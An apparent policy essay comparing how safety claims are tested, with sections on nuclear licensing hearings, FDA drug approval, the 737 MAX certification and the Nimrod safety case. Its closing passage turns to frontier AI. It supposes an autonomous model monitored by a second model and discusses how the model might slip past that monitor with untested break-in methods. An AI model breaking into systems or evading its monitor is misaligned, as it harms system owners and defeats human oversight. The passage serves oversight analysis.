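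A full test would have meant breaking the main pipe of a fuelled power station. Since 1963 the AEC had planned to test a smaller reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), but the project was years behind schedule. So the manufacturers relied on computer models, supported by experiments on parts of the problem, such as spraying or flooding bundles of electrically heated rods.

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran a series of experiments on a small rig called Semiscale. Its electrically heated core was about nine inches tall, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. The engineers opened a break, let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant from reaching the core as calculations had predicted it would. About 90 percent of it flowed out through the break, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, by the NRC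 historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock.

The AEC and the manufacturers replied, correctly, that a rig as tiny as Semiscale could not represent a power reactor. This meant that its tests could not show that the cooling would work in a reactor, any more than they could show that it would fail. The tests had at least shown that the models could be wrong about where the water went.

In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria, which took effect without a prior hearing. A company had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300 °F (1,260 °C). For the most common type of reactor, it also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the vessel was still emptying would be lost. This was a sensible response to the Idaho result because analysts no longer needed to predict how much of that water got through, though they still had to predict what happened afterwards.

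### Two years of testimony

The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group of Boston-area academics, argued in a July 1971 report that the tests gave no basis for licensing more reactors. Local groups raised the same objection in one licensing case after another. The AEC opened a single national rulemaking hearing in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 January 1972 to avoid arguing the point separately at each plant.

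A rulemaking normally needs only written comments, but the AEC also let participants cross-examine witnesses, though it did not give them the discovery rights of a trial. The agency had regularly held trial-type hearings since the 1950s. According to NRC (2004), the notice that ended routine party questioning, the AEC had believed that sworn testimony and cross-examination would settle complex safety questions better and build public confidence. A 1961 study added that formal hearings helped the AEC answer suspicions that its promotional side was influencing its safety judgements.

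About sixty groups formed the Consolidated National Intervenors. Their lawyer, Myron Cherry, shared the questioning with Daniel Ford of the Union, a young researcher who had studied economics and had no engineering degree. Ford had prepared with Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cherry and Ford questioned a panel of AEC regulatory staff that included Stephen Hanauer, who had led the task force behind the interim criteria. They also questioned scientists from Oak Ridge and Idaho and witnesses for the reactor manufacturers. The manufacturers and electricity companies had the same right to question the other side.

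The hearing lasted 125 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. It showed that the AEC's experts were divided. In June 1971, two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in a memo that nobody could define the system's performance with enough assurance to provide a clear basis for licensing. The AEC issued the interim criteria that month anyway. At the hearing, both men had to explain their objections in public.

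Philip Rittenhouse, who studied fuel failure at Oak Ridge, also had reservations about the criteria. One concern at the laboratory was that hot cladding could swell and burst, partly blocking the channels that emergency cooling water had to flow through. When asked whether anyone agreed with him, Rittenhouse named colleagues who shared his doubts. J. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that AEC headquarters had restricted what his researchers could report.

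Some of the doubt arose outside cross-examination. In February 1972 Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he had "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations", especially without full-scale experiments to check them. Weinberg was not opposed to nuclear power and had helped invent the type of reactor in question. In his letter, he made the intervenors' main technical point about as clearly as anyone did during the 125 days of hearings.

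Cherry and Ford were also well prepared. Ford and Kendall had visited Oak Ridge before the hearing and talked to scientists there, and they obtained internal AEC papers. It is therefore hard to credit live questioning alone for what the hearing revealed. A lawyer without those contacts and memos might have questioned the same panel for a week without learning Rittenhouse's name. Still, the memos alone could easily have been dismissed as preliminary views that their writers later abandoned, had the writers not said under oath that they still held them.

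### The 1973 criteria

The AEC's commissioners announced their decision on 28 December 1973. The rule, section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations, still applies to most American reactors. It requires the company to calculate how its emergency cooling would perform in a range of loss-of-coolant accidents and to meet five criteria:

| What the calculation must show | Limit |
|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) |
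| Cladding consumed by oxidation at any point | 17% of its thickness |
| Hydrogen from cladding reacting with water or steam | 1% of the amount if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
| Shape of the core | Still possible to cool |
| Cooling afterwards | Continues for as long as decay heat requires |

The temperature limit was 100 °F lower than in 1971, mainly because of experiments at Oak Ridge in which David Hobson squeezed rings of oxidised cladding until they broke. Rings heated to about 2,400 °F were much more brittle than similarly oxidised rings heated to 2,200 °F or less. The commissioners wanted the cladding to keep some ability to bend so that it would survive the shock of cold water. By the end of the hearing, their own staff also supported the lower limit.

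A companion text, Appendix K, specifies assumptions for the calculation. Analysts must start with the reactor at 102% of its licensed power and use 1.2 times the decay heat in a 1971 industry standard. Together, these assumptions make the calculated decay heat about 22% higher than the standard would predict at licensed power (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). For a break in a pipe that carries water into the vessel, analysts must also subtract the emergency water injected during the period when steam could sweep it out, as the interim criteria had required.

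Neither side got what it wanted. The intervenors had argued that no calculation could support a licence until someone had tested the models at a much larger scale. The AEC kept the models and added margins for what it did not know. This was a reasonable compromise for licensing reactors without a full-scale test, and the margins were explicit enough to check in a later experiment.

### What LOFT found

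LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant experiment with nuclear fuel in December 1978, nearly five years after the rule. The reactor could produce 50 megawatts of heat and had about one-sixtieth the volume of a commercial plant, with a core roughly half as tall. The operators simulated a complete break in a main inlet pipe while running at half power. The cladding temperature peaked at about 520 °C, less than half the 1,204 °C limit, and the emergency system refilled the vessel.

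Water returned to the core and cooled the fuel earlier than analysts had expected, which helped keep the temperature down. A similar test in May 1979, at higher power, peaked at about 640 °C. In 1982 the operators made conditions harsher by changing how the coolant pumps slowed down, so that less water flowed through the core early on. That test peaked at about 800 °C, still well below the limit.

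So the AEC's basic claim, that emergency cooling would keep the core from melting after a large pipe break, looks right. LOFT could not settle everything, because it was a scale model. In the 1980s, a rig in Mannheim, Germany, with a full-size reactor vessel but no nuclear fuel, provided further support. Steam did carry emergency water out near the broken pipe, as it had in Semiscale. But Semiscale had greatly exaggerated the effect, because on the far side of the full-size vessel, water ran down towards the core more easily than the small rigs had suggested.

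None of this shows that the AEC had proved its claim in 1971. The later tests suggest that the intervenors would have been wrong to expect failure, but not that they were wrong to ask for proof. By 1988 the NRC considered the Appendix K method so conservative that it let companies use realistic calculations instead, as long as they accounted for the uncertainty.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 exposed a different gap. Coolant escaped through a stuck valve, a far smaller opening than the broken pipe that had dominated the hearing. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the water, and about half the core melted. Cross-examination explores the questions that the parties think are important, and in the long 1972 hearing they had concentrated on whether the machinery would cope with the largest break. They had paid much less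 attention to what the operators might do during a small one.

### The judges take over the questions

The NRC began moving away from trial-type procedures in the 1980s, first for licences to handle radioactive materials. By 1998 it was considering the change for reactors. Its general counsel, Karen Cyr, held a workshop in October 1999. She reported to the commissioners in *Proposed Rule Revising 10 CFR Part 2* (Cyr, 2000) that industry representatives generally supported informal hearings, while public interest groups wanted cross-examination in every case.

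Cyr's draft made an exception for reactor cases with many very complex issues, which could go to a formal hearing if formal procedures would clearly help. She thought it possible, even likely, that many contested reactor cases would qualify. A dispute like the one over emergency cooling surely would have. The final rule of 2004 kept only the narrow exception for eyewitnesses and motives.

Under the informal procedure, Subpart L, each side first files written testimony, and the other side normally has 20 days to file a rebuttal. Under the July 2026 eCFR text, the rancher can send the board proposed questions for the company's witnesses within the same 20 days, and he has another seven days for questions about the rebuttal. He need not show them to the company in advance. The board can ask his questions, reword them or leave them out.

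At the hearing, only the judges or someone they appoint may question the witnesses. The rancher's lawyer cannot submit a new question after an unexpected answer unless the judges ask for one. In the earlier example, the judges would have to notice on their own that a "well-mixed region" rules out a stagnant layer. Judges with engineering training might well notice, but the lawyer's expert, who has spent months on that model, is more likely to.

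The rancher can file a motion to cross-examine. He must attach a plan that identifies the issue, his goal and a line of questions that could achieve it. Only the board sees the plan until it has decided the issue, so the witness cannot rehearse. Under section 2.1204, the board may grant the motion only if party questioning is "necessary to ensure the development of an adequate record for decision". The fast-track procedure for simple cases uses much the same test but lets a party make the request orally.

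This is awkward for an intervenor, because he must predict the useful answers to get permission for live questioning, and the best reason for live questioning is that nobody knows where an answer may lead. His plan can describe an assumption he already suspects, but hardly one he has not yet thought of.

Someone like Rosen would also be harder to question today. The NRC staff must take part in a Subpart L hearing as a party only in certain cases, such as when it has refused the application or the board orders it to help with an issue. If it does take part, a senior official chooses who testifies for it, and will probably prefer witnesses who agree with the staff's conclusions.

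### *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States*

Citizens Awareness Network, an anti-nuclear group in New England, and several other organisations challenged the 2004 rule in the federal appeals court in Boston. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act requires formal, "on the record" hearings, and that the new procedures did not meet the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for such hearings.

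In its 2004 notice, the NRC answered the first point by saying that section 189a requires only "a hearing". When Congress leaves out the words "on the record", courts presume that an informal hearing is enough. The groups could reply that Congress had twice passed laws making exceptions to formal procedures in nuclear hearings, which would have been unnecessary if nothing required those procedures. The NRC attributed the exceptions merely to the drafters' caution, and conceded that no court had settled the question.

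The Boston court also left open whether the formal standard applied. It upheld the rule in December 2004 because it found that the new procedures met that standard anyway. The Administrative Procedure Act has only ever entitled parties to the cross-examination required for "a full and true disclosure of the facts". The NRC assured the court that its own test, whether cross-examination was needed for an adequate record, meant the same in practice, and the judges accepted this.

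The court upheld the rules with some reluctance. It said they might come close to the limit of what the Act permits, and warned that its decision would not protect the NRC if the agency applied them more harshly than it had promised. If a board refuses an intervenor's motion to cross-examine, he can therefore still argue that the record in his case is not a full disclosure without cross-examination. He would need to show the court what he could not find out, which is difficult for much the same reason that the motion was.

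### Oral hearings under the 2026 rule

Until the recent change, Section 2.1206 required Subpart L hearings to be oral unless every party agreed to a written one, so an intervenor could at least insist on seeing the witnesses answer.

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that hearings continue to rely mainly on written statements, and that the board's judges could hold oral sessions "when necessary". It also proposed removing the little-used route from Subpart L to a formal hearing. The NRC said it aimed to fit the procedure to the dispute "rather than always mandating formal procedures", but its rules had made informal hearings the norm for reactors since 2004.

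Published summaries do not yet make clear whether these two changes survived into the final rule of November 2026. National Law Review names two proposals that the NRC dropped, and neither concerns oral hearings or the formal route, but it does not list these changes among those adopted either. Newsroom America reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule "preserves public participation", and a hearing on paper would arguably fit that description. An intervenor in a new case should check the amended sections 2.1206 and 2.310 before relying on either right.

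Under the first change, a board could rule out questioning by the parties simply by choosing a written hearing, because section 2.1204 allows a motion for cross-examination only in an oral one. The board would not have to consider whether the record needed it, and the assurance that persuaded the Boston court would then look weaker. Removing the formal route would have less effect on most technical disputes, because the route is seldom open to them, but it could close off the rancher's best way of asking why the company left out the sensor memo.

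According to National Law Review, the new rule extends Subpart L to disputes over transferring a licence to another company. A licensing board now hears these disputes. Previously, the commissioners presided over them under a separate procedure.

The earlier start of hearings will also affect what anyone can ask. If the board hears witnesses before the staff has finished its review, a staff engineer can truthfully answer that she has not yet reached a conclusion. Cherry and Ford already had the interim criteria, so they could ask the staff to defend each number. If the schedule still has room, a board could recall the staff's witnesses for a short session once the review is out.

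### Who should ask the questions?

Industry lawyers and the NRC make two main arguments against questioning by the parties. The first is that trial-type procedures were slow and expensive and, according to the agency's 2004 notice, unnecessary for a good record in most cases. The second is that judges should act as technical fact-finders, as the NRC wanted, and decide what they need to know and ask for it. A board usually includes two members with scientific or engineering training, who don't represent any party and have no reason to embarrass anyone.

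The emergency cooling hearing gives them some support. It took 125 days, and much of that time was spent on the AEC's conduct and on fights over documents. The temperature limit changed largely because of Hobson's broken rings, which he could have reported in writing. Expert judges can also find gaps without help from an opposing lawyer. At Oyster Creek, one of the judges, Anthony Baratta, pressed for further studies.

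A rancher who cannot afford a lawyer may even do better under the present system, because amateurs are often bad at cross-examination. He can send his questions to the board and let a nuclear engineer ask them properly.

Public interest groups have the stronger argument about disagreement among officials, though. Judges who work for the same agency have no strong motive to ask a staff witness which colleagues disagree with her. The AEC had the Rosen and Colmar memo for months before the hearing and issued its criteria anyway. The intervenors had good reason to ask about the disagreement, and they did. It seems unwise to rely on a board to ask the same thing, although a curious one might have.

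The argument about delay is weaker than it looks, because the AEC could go on licensing reactors under the interim criteria while the hearing continued. A shorter hearing would mainly have brought in the stricter rule sooner. Routine cross-examination also can't explain why hearings are slow now. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) still called the procedures "formalistic, lengthy and costly", 22 years after the NRC had taken most of the questioning away from the parties. Written procedures can be unwieldy too. Cyr complained in 2000 that the informal hearings of the time sometimes produced a massive paper record, full of untested material that made decisions harder.

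A time limit would meet most of the objection. If the opposing side gets two hours with each of six expert witnesses, the questioning takes 12 hours, or about two days in a schedule of 11 months or more. Cherry and Ford could not have asked Hanauer's panel everything they wanted to in two hours, but they probably could have established that the staff disagreed and what about.

Boards could limit cross-examination to contentions about safety features that nobody has tested in the relevant conditions, where much depends on the judgement of a few specialists. For ordinary disputes, such as those about the wording of a maintenance plan, the judges' questions should be enough. Section 2.1207 already allows a board to pause after its own questions and invite the parties to propose others based on what the witness has just said. This would give the rancher's engineer a chance to point out what "well-mixed"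 means.

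## Medicines, aircraft and British reactors

American law gives the rancher several ways to contest a reactor, but it offers much less to someone who doubts a new medicine or airliner. Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers must also show that their products are safe, but they mostly make their case to their regulator alone. Britain now leaves reactor safety largely to the regulator too. In the 1980s a public inquiry spent two years on a single reactor, but planning examinations now normally take six months and mostly leave safety out.

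### Medicines

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company, known as the sponsor, runs the trials or pays others to run them. It must submit full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works, under the statute reproduced by ProPublica. FDA doctors and statisticians then check the results, often by reanalysing the data on individual patients.

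The sponsor must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute, as quoted by the D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court, defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. In a well-controlled trial, half the patients might take the drug and half a dummy pill, without knowing which they have. Even a distinguished doctor's confidence in a treatment does not count as proof. This standard is stricter than the "substantial evidence" test elsewhere in American administrative law, an undemanding one that courts apply when they review an agency's findings.

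A drug's sponsor bears the burden of proof. The FDA must refuse a drug that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). The regulations in the eCFR also list insufficient information about safety as a ground for refusal, so the agency need not show that a drug is harmful. The rancher's first draft contention, which was only that nobody knew whether the cooling system would work, would have been close to a winning argument against a drug, but drug law gives an outsider nowhere to file it.

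Even a good trial leaves part of a drug's safety claim untested. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. At that rate, a million users would include about 1,000 cases. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval and can require further studies.

Outsiders get their best view of an application when the FDA consults an advisory committee. The members, mostly doctors and statisticians from outside the agency, question the sponsor and FDA staff in public and then usually vote. Members of the public can speak for a few minutes each, but they have no right to question the sponsor's experts. The FDA generally chooses whether to call a meeting, and it can ignore the vote. In November 2020, none of a committee's 11 voting members accepted a trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence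 that the drug worked. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, relying instead on its effect on protein deposits in the brain.

Anyone can also file a citizen petition, for example to ask the FDA to require another trial before it approves a drug. The agency must respond within 180 days, though it may reply only that it needs more time. The main difficulty is knowing what to ask for, because the FDA normally keeps the contents of an unapproved application confidential and will not confirm that the application exists unless the company has disclosed it.

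The law gives a hearing to the company but not to its critics. In the 1975 case, the D.C. Circuit ordered the FDA to give a manufacturer a hearing after the agency refused to approve its drug, Cothyrobal. A patient who thinks the FDA has been too lenient has no matching right before approval. This is defensible because applications contain trade secrets and medical records, and a contested hearing could keep a useful drug from people who are dying. FDA reviewers also work with much of the raw data, which makes them a stronger check than officials who read only a summary. But this arrangement relies on the agency to take its reviewers' doubts seriously.

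### The aspartame board

Food additives are an exception, because people who would be adversely affected by an approval can object and ask for a hearing. In July 1974 the FDA approved the sweetener aspartame, made by G.D. Searle, for use in dry foods. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how amino acids damage animals' brains, objected, as did James Turner, a consumer lawyer. They agreed to give up a formal hearing if three independent scientists judged the dispute instead. The FDA had never used this procedure, called a public board of inquiry.

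The board took more than five years to meet. An FDA task force questioned the quality of some of Searle's animal studies, and in December 1975 the agency suspended the approval. FDA staff and a group of university pathologists then audited 15 studies. They found discrepancies but none serious enough to invalidate the results, according to *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. While preparing for the hearing, Olney noticed in the FDA's files that some rats fed aspartame had brain tumours. The FDA added the tumours to the agenda, although its food bureau disagreed with him.

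Searle, the food bureau and the objectors each nominated five people, and the FDA's acting commissioner chose one from each list to sit on the board. The hearing took three days in early 1980. In October the board agreed with Searle that aspartame would not cause the kind of brain damage Olney feared. But it could not rule out that aspartame might cause brain tumours, so it withdrew the approval until someone had done more animal tests.

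In one two-year study, 12 of 320 rats given aspartame developed brain tumours, compared with one of 120 rats in the control group. If aspartame had no effect and the 13 tumours had occurred at random among the rats, the control group would have had one or none about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence of harm, but it gives little reassurance that aspartame is safe.

The board also thought that tumours might become more common at higher doses. The four groups, from the lowest dose to the highest, had 4, 1, 5 and 2 tumours, which does not look like a trend. The numbers rose with the dose only when the board combined the groups into a lower half with five tumours and an upper half with seven. One of the seven was a rare tumour that had probably started before the rat was born, and so before it ate any aspartame.

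In July 1981 Arthur Hull Hayes, who had become FDA commissioner that spring and had the final say, reversed the board's decision on tumours and approved the sweetener. In FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), he accepted that Searle had to prove safety and that an additive in a "grey area", shown to be neither safe nor unsafe, might need more testing. He did not think aspartame was in the grey area. The board had relied on published studies in which fewer than 1% of untreated rats developed brain tumours, which made the rates in Searle's studies look unusual. Hayes cited a government programme that had found tumours in 2.2% of untreated rats of the same strain, close to the rate of about 2% in Searle's control groups.

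Some of Hayes's advisers disagreed with him. Three of the five who reviewed the tumour question did not think Searle's studies settled it, according to GAO. UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987) reported that FDA statistician Satya Dubey had called the data "worrisome" in an internal memo. GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressed Hayes to approve aspartame, and panel members said he had heard their concerns.

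The FDA did apply the rule that doubt counts against the company. Ten months before its aspartame decision, the agency refused another sweetener because its safety had not been shown, in *Cyclamate (Cyclamic Acid, Calcium Cyclamate, and Sodium Cyclamate), Commissioner's Decision* (1980). But such a rule helps only if the person deciding agrees that there is doubt. Three independent scientists and most of the advisers on the question had doubts about aspartame, but the commissioner did not.

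Limits on the objectors' rights also affected the evidence. When they showed the board a photograph of rat feed containing large lumps of a test chemical, which the rats might have avoided eating, the board declined to examine how Searle had run its studies. It said it could not do so in three days and that the audits had already covered the subject. Hayes then cited a new Japanese rat study to support his decision, but acknowledged that the hearing participants had not critiqued it. His decision did not depend on that study, but it would have been fairer to let Olney respond first.

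The FDA approved aspartame for fizzy drinks in 1983 and refused requests for another hearing. According to an FDA timeline, the agency has reviewed more than 100 studies of aspartame and still considers it safe. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" on limited evidence, while a separate expert committee left its recommended intake unchanged. Hayes was probably right about the risk. The board's caution would have delayed Searle by a few more years, which seems tolerable for a sweetener nobody urgently needed.

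The FDA convened another board in 1983, on the contraceptive injection Depo-Provera. This time the manufacturer, Upjohn, was contesting the agency's refusal to approve the drug.

### Aircraft

An American aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets the airworthiness standards, using calculations, ground tests and test flights. If it fails to show this, it gets no certificate. The FAA is responsible for checking the evidence, but Congress allows it to delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's own employees, who stay on the company's payroll while they make findings for the government. In the late 2010s, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff.

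Delegation creates a conflict of interest, but the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to replace the company employees who do this work, and they know the aircraft better than a visiting official would. The arrangement is riskiest for assumptions that the company has never tested properly, because the people most likely to notice them work for the company.

Testing alone cannot show that an airliner is safe enough. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this through test flights would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers therefore analyse how each system could fail and how bad the result would be. Their rating of a failure's severity often depends on how they expect the pilots to respond.

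Boeing made such an assumption about the 737 MAX. Its large engines sat further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that responded by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In its final form the software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

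Boeing classed this failure as "major", well below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within about four seconds. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the design could not have depended on a single sensor, so the case for the simpler design depended partly on that assumption about pilots.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the simulator moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In a real aircraft, the faulty sensor also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing had not assessed how pilots would cope with all of this at once. A 2020 report by a committee of the House of Representatives said that one Boeing test pilot had taken more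 than ten seconds to respond even in the simpler simulation. The committee found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result and did not pass it on.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew in the same aircraft had switched off the motor that moved the tail, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. So the assumption had some support, but Boeing needed to know how often ordinary crews would succeed, and it could not learn that from its tests.

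Outsiders had almost no chance to raise the problem before approval. When existing standards do not cover a new design feature, the FAA can propose "special conditions" and invite public comment. It did not do that for MCAS, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Airline pilots were the outsiders most likely to question a four-second response, but most did not know the system existed.

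The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 dealt mainly with the relationship between manufacturers and the FAA. The FAA must now review the assumptions about human behaviour in critical design features before it delegates the related findings. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA approves the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

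These changes are sensible, and the first addresses the MCAS mistake almost exactly. But the law gave outsiders no right to contest a new certificate. In 2020, the public could comment on the changes the FAA proposed before it let the 737 MAX fly again. When a passengers' group asked for the technical documents behind that decision, the FAA withheld much of the material as commercially confidential, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2023.

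### British reactors and Sizewell

In Britain the company that will run a reactor writes its safety case, and the nuclear regulator, ONR, assesses it. A company with a site licence still cannot start nuclear construction until ONR is satisfied with the pre-construction safety case. It then needs permission for each later stage up to commercial operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Outstanding issues in Sizewell C nuclear site licence application*. On paper, then, the project cannot go ahead while doubts remain unresolved. If ONR prosecutes a company for failing to reduce risks so far as was reasonably practicable, the Health and Safety at Work Act requires the company to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

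The public's role in these decisions has changed much more than the company's burden of proof. In the early 1980s, the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build Sizewell B, Britain's first pressurised water reactor for generating electricity, on the Suffolk coast. The government ordered a public inquiry under Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister. According to The National Archives' *Sizewell B Inquiry*, it opened in January 1983, sat for 340 days and covered, among other subjects, the reactor's safety features and the nuclear inspectorate's views on them. According to Kay's *Meeting of closed minds* (2001), it heard 195 witnesses and received over 4,000 letters of objection.

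Objectors could cross-examine the board's experts, as critics had done at the American emergency cooling hearings a decade earlier. Some of the subjects were also the same, such as loss-of-coolant accidents and computer modelling, which Layfield's report covers according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. Layfield recommended approval, but he also wrote that "there are no reliable methods yet for quantifying human error", a weakness that Boeing's engineers would have recognised. The opposition's energy spokesman read the passage to Parliament (Hansard, 1987).

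The economist John Kay thinks the whole inquiry was a waste of time. He writes that Layfield had to choose between the board's competent but one-sided presentation and the incoherent demands of protesters. Kay would have preferred an inquiry team with the power and resources to investigate for itself. This is a fair criticism of leaving everything to opposing barristers, though Layfield had four expert assessors and commissioned independent advice on costs. An inquiry can investigate for itself and still let opponents ask questions.

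The timing was a more serious problem. Objectors had 340 days of hearings but could not question anyone about the final version of the main safety document, the pre-construction safety report, because it was not finished until after they ended. In February 1987, almost two years after the hearings, the inspectorate still could not grant a licence. The government approved the station that March, and in April the inspectorate and the generating board were still finalising the report, according to Hansard. The licence was later based on that report, and the government put a copy in Parliament's libraries (Hansard, 1988).

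### The planning examination today

Large power stations now follow a different procedure under the *Planning Act 2008*. Planning inspectors examine the application mainly in writing, and normally have six months to do so. They must hold a hearing on a particular issue if they think one is needed to examine it adequately or to give someone a fair chance. Any interested party can also insist on an open hearing where people may speak. But the inspectors are supposed to ask the questions themselves. According to the Act's explanatory notes, they let other people question a speaker only if this is necessary for adequate testing or fairness. American licensing boards use a similar test.

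Sizewell C, a larger station next to Sizewell B, went through this procedure between April and October 2021. Five inspectors examined the proposal, and a local opposition group with about 280 supporters made written submissions and spoke at hearings, according to a court judgment published by Estates Gazette (2023). The inspectors recommended refusal, largely because the company had not settled where the station's permanent water supply would come from. The minister approved it anyway in July 2022, which surprised even the local MP, Thérèse Coffey.

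Suppose the company with the pumpless reactor applied to build it in Suffolk. A neighbouring farmer could become an interested party by registering and briefly stating his concerns. He would not need an expert or a precise contention, so he could join much more easily than the rancher. But if he brought up stagnant layers of hot fluid, the inspectors would probably tell him that reactor safety was a matter for ONR. They can also disregard objections to the merits of national policy. He could write to ONR, which publishes summaries of its assessments, but he could not question the company's engineers or make ONR hold a hearing.

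This division of labour has advantages. Planning inspectors are often planners, lawyers or civil engineers, and ONR's specialists are much better qualified to judge a computer model of natural circulation. The examination is also far shorter than the Sizewell B inquiry. A 2025 review of nuclear regulation proposed speeding up planning decisions further by allowing ministers to delay them only in exceptional cases and with the prime minister's approval, according to Burges Salmon's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. The disadvantage is that nobody outside the company and the regulator can test the safety case by questioning the people who wrote it.

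### The Nimrod safety case

Britain's best-known example of a safety case that nobody tested properly is the one for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to decades-old design flaws. The safety case, completed the year before the fire, should have found them.

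BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe, and did not tell the ministry how much was unfinished. The project team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that everyone had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a formality. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

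Formally, the ministry had an independent check and a duty to deal with each hazard, but the aircraft could still fly with hazards unresolved, so there was no penalty for leaving them that way. Requiring proof of safety has little effect if the person who receives the evidence has already decided to accept it.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a talk to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described other ways safety cases go wrong. For example, consultants write long documents about equipment they may never have seen, and auditors check whether a company followed the procedure instead of whether its argument is sound. He still considered safety cases invaluable, but wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain an aircraft to help write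 them. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. Aircrew have a strong reason to ask awkward questions because their lives depend on the answers, although they are not outsiders in the legal sense. Haddon-Cave stated that the ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations.

A British reactor operator faces a much stronger check than the Nimrod team did, because ONR is independent and can refuse permission. ONR's inspectors can still miss an assumption that the operator never wrote down, as the FAA did with MCAS.

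### Burdens and rights are separate choices

Lawmakers can put a heavy burden of proof on a company without letting its critics take part, as American drug law largely does. The American chemicals law of 1976 did the reverse. It required the government to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk before banning it, and it let interested parties cross-examine witnesses about disputed facts. When the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, the industry challenged the ban, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of it. The court held that the agency had not justified the ban and criticised it for refusing to let some witnesses be cross-examined.

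Making the company prove its safety claim gives it a reason to run the missing test, while letting outsiders question the claim makes it more likely that someone will notice which test is missing. Boeing had to prove the 737 MAX was safe, but its critics could not see the assumption about how pilots would react. The FAA could fix much of that without holding trials, by publishing the main assumptions about pilots' reactions and inviting airline crews to comment before it certifies a design. Manufacturers would have to reveal a little about their systems, but pilots need to know most of it anyway.

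| | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Who loses if doubt remains | What outsiders can do before approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Sponsor | FDA, sometimes with an advisory committee | Sponsor | File a petition or speak briefly at a committee meeting |
| US food additives | Manufacturer | FDA | Manufacturer | Send comments; the right to request a hearing comes after approval |
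| US aircraft | Manufacturer | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | Manufacturer | Comment on special conditions, if the FAA proposes any |
| British reactors | Future operator | ONR | Future operator | Join the planning examination, which mostly leaves reactor safety to ONR |

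## Who must analyse an AI developer's safety claims before release

The FDA, the FAA and Britain's ONR can each block a product by withholding approval. No agency in the United States or the European Union has comparable power over frontier AI models. The developer runs the tests, judges the results and decides when to release the model. The law may require it to write down its reasoning, and in Europe it often has to bring in outside evaluators, but it does not have to convince anyone that the model is safe before customers use it.

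Suppose a developer has built a model that can work unattended on customers' computers for days. The company claims that a second model, which monitors the first, would catch it if it tried to break into another system. Staff have staged 300 break-ins, and the monitor caught every one. By the same arithmetic as for the pumpless reactor, the monitor could still miss up to about 1% of attempts, and even that limit holds only if real attempts resemble the staged ones. An outside researcher doubts that they do, because the staff wrote the staged attempts and the model might find a method they didn't think of.

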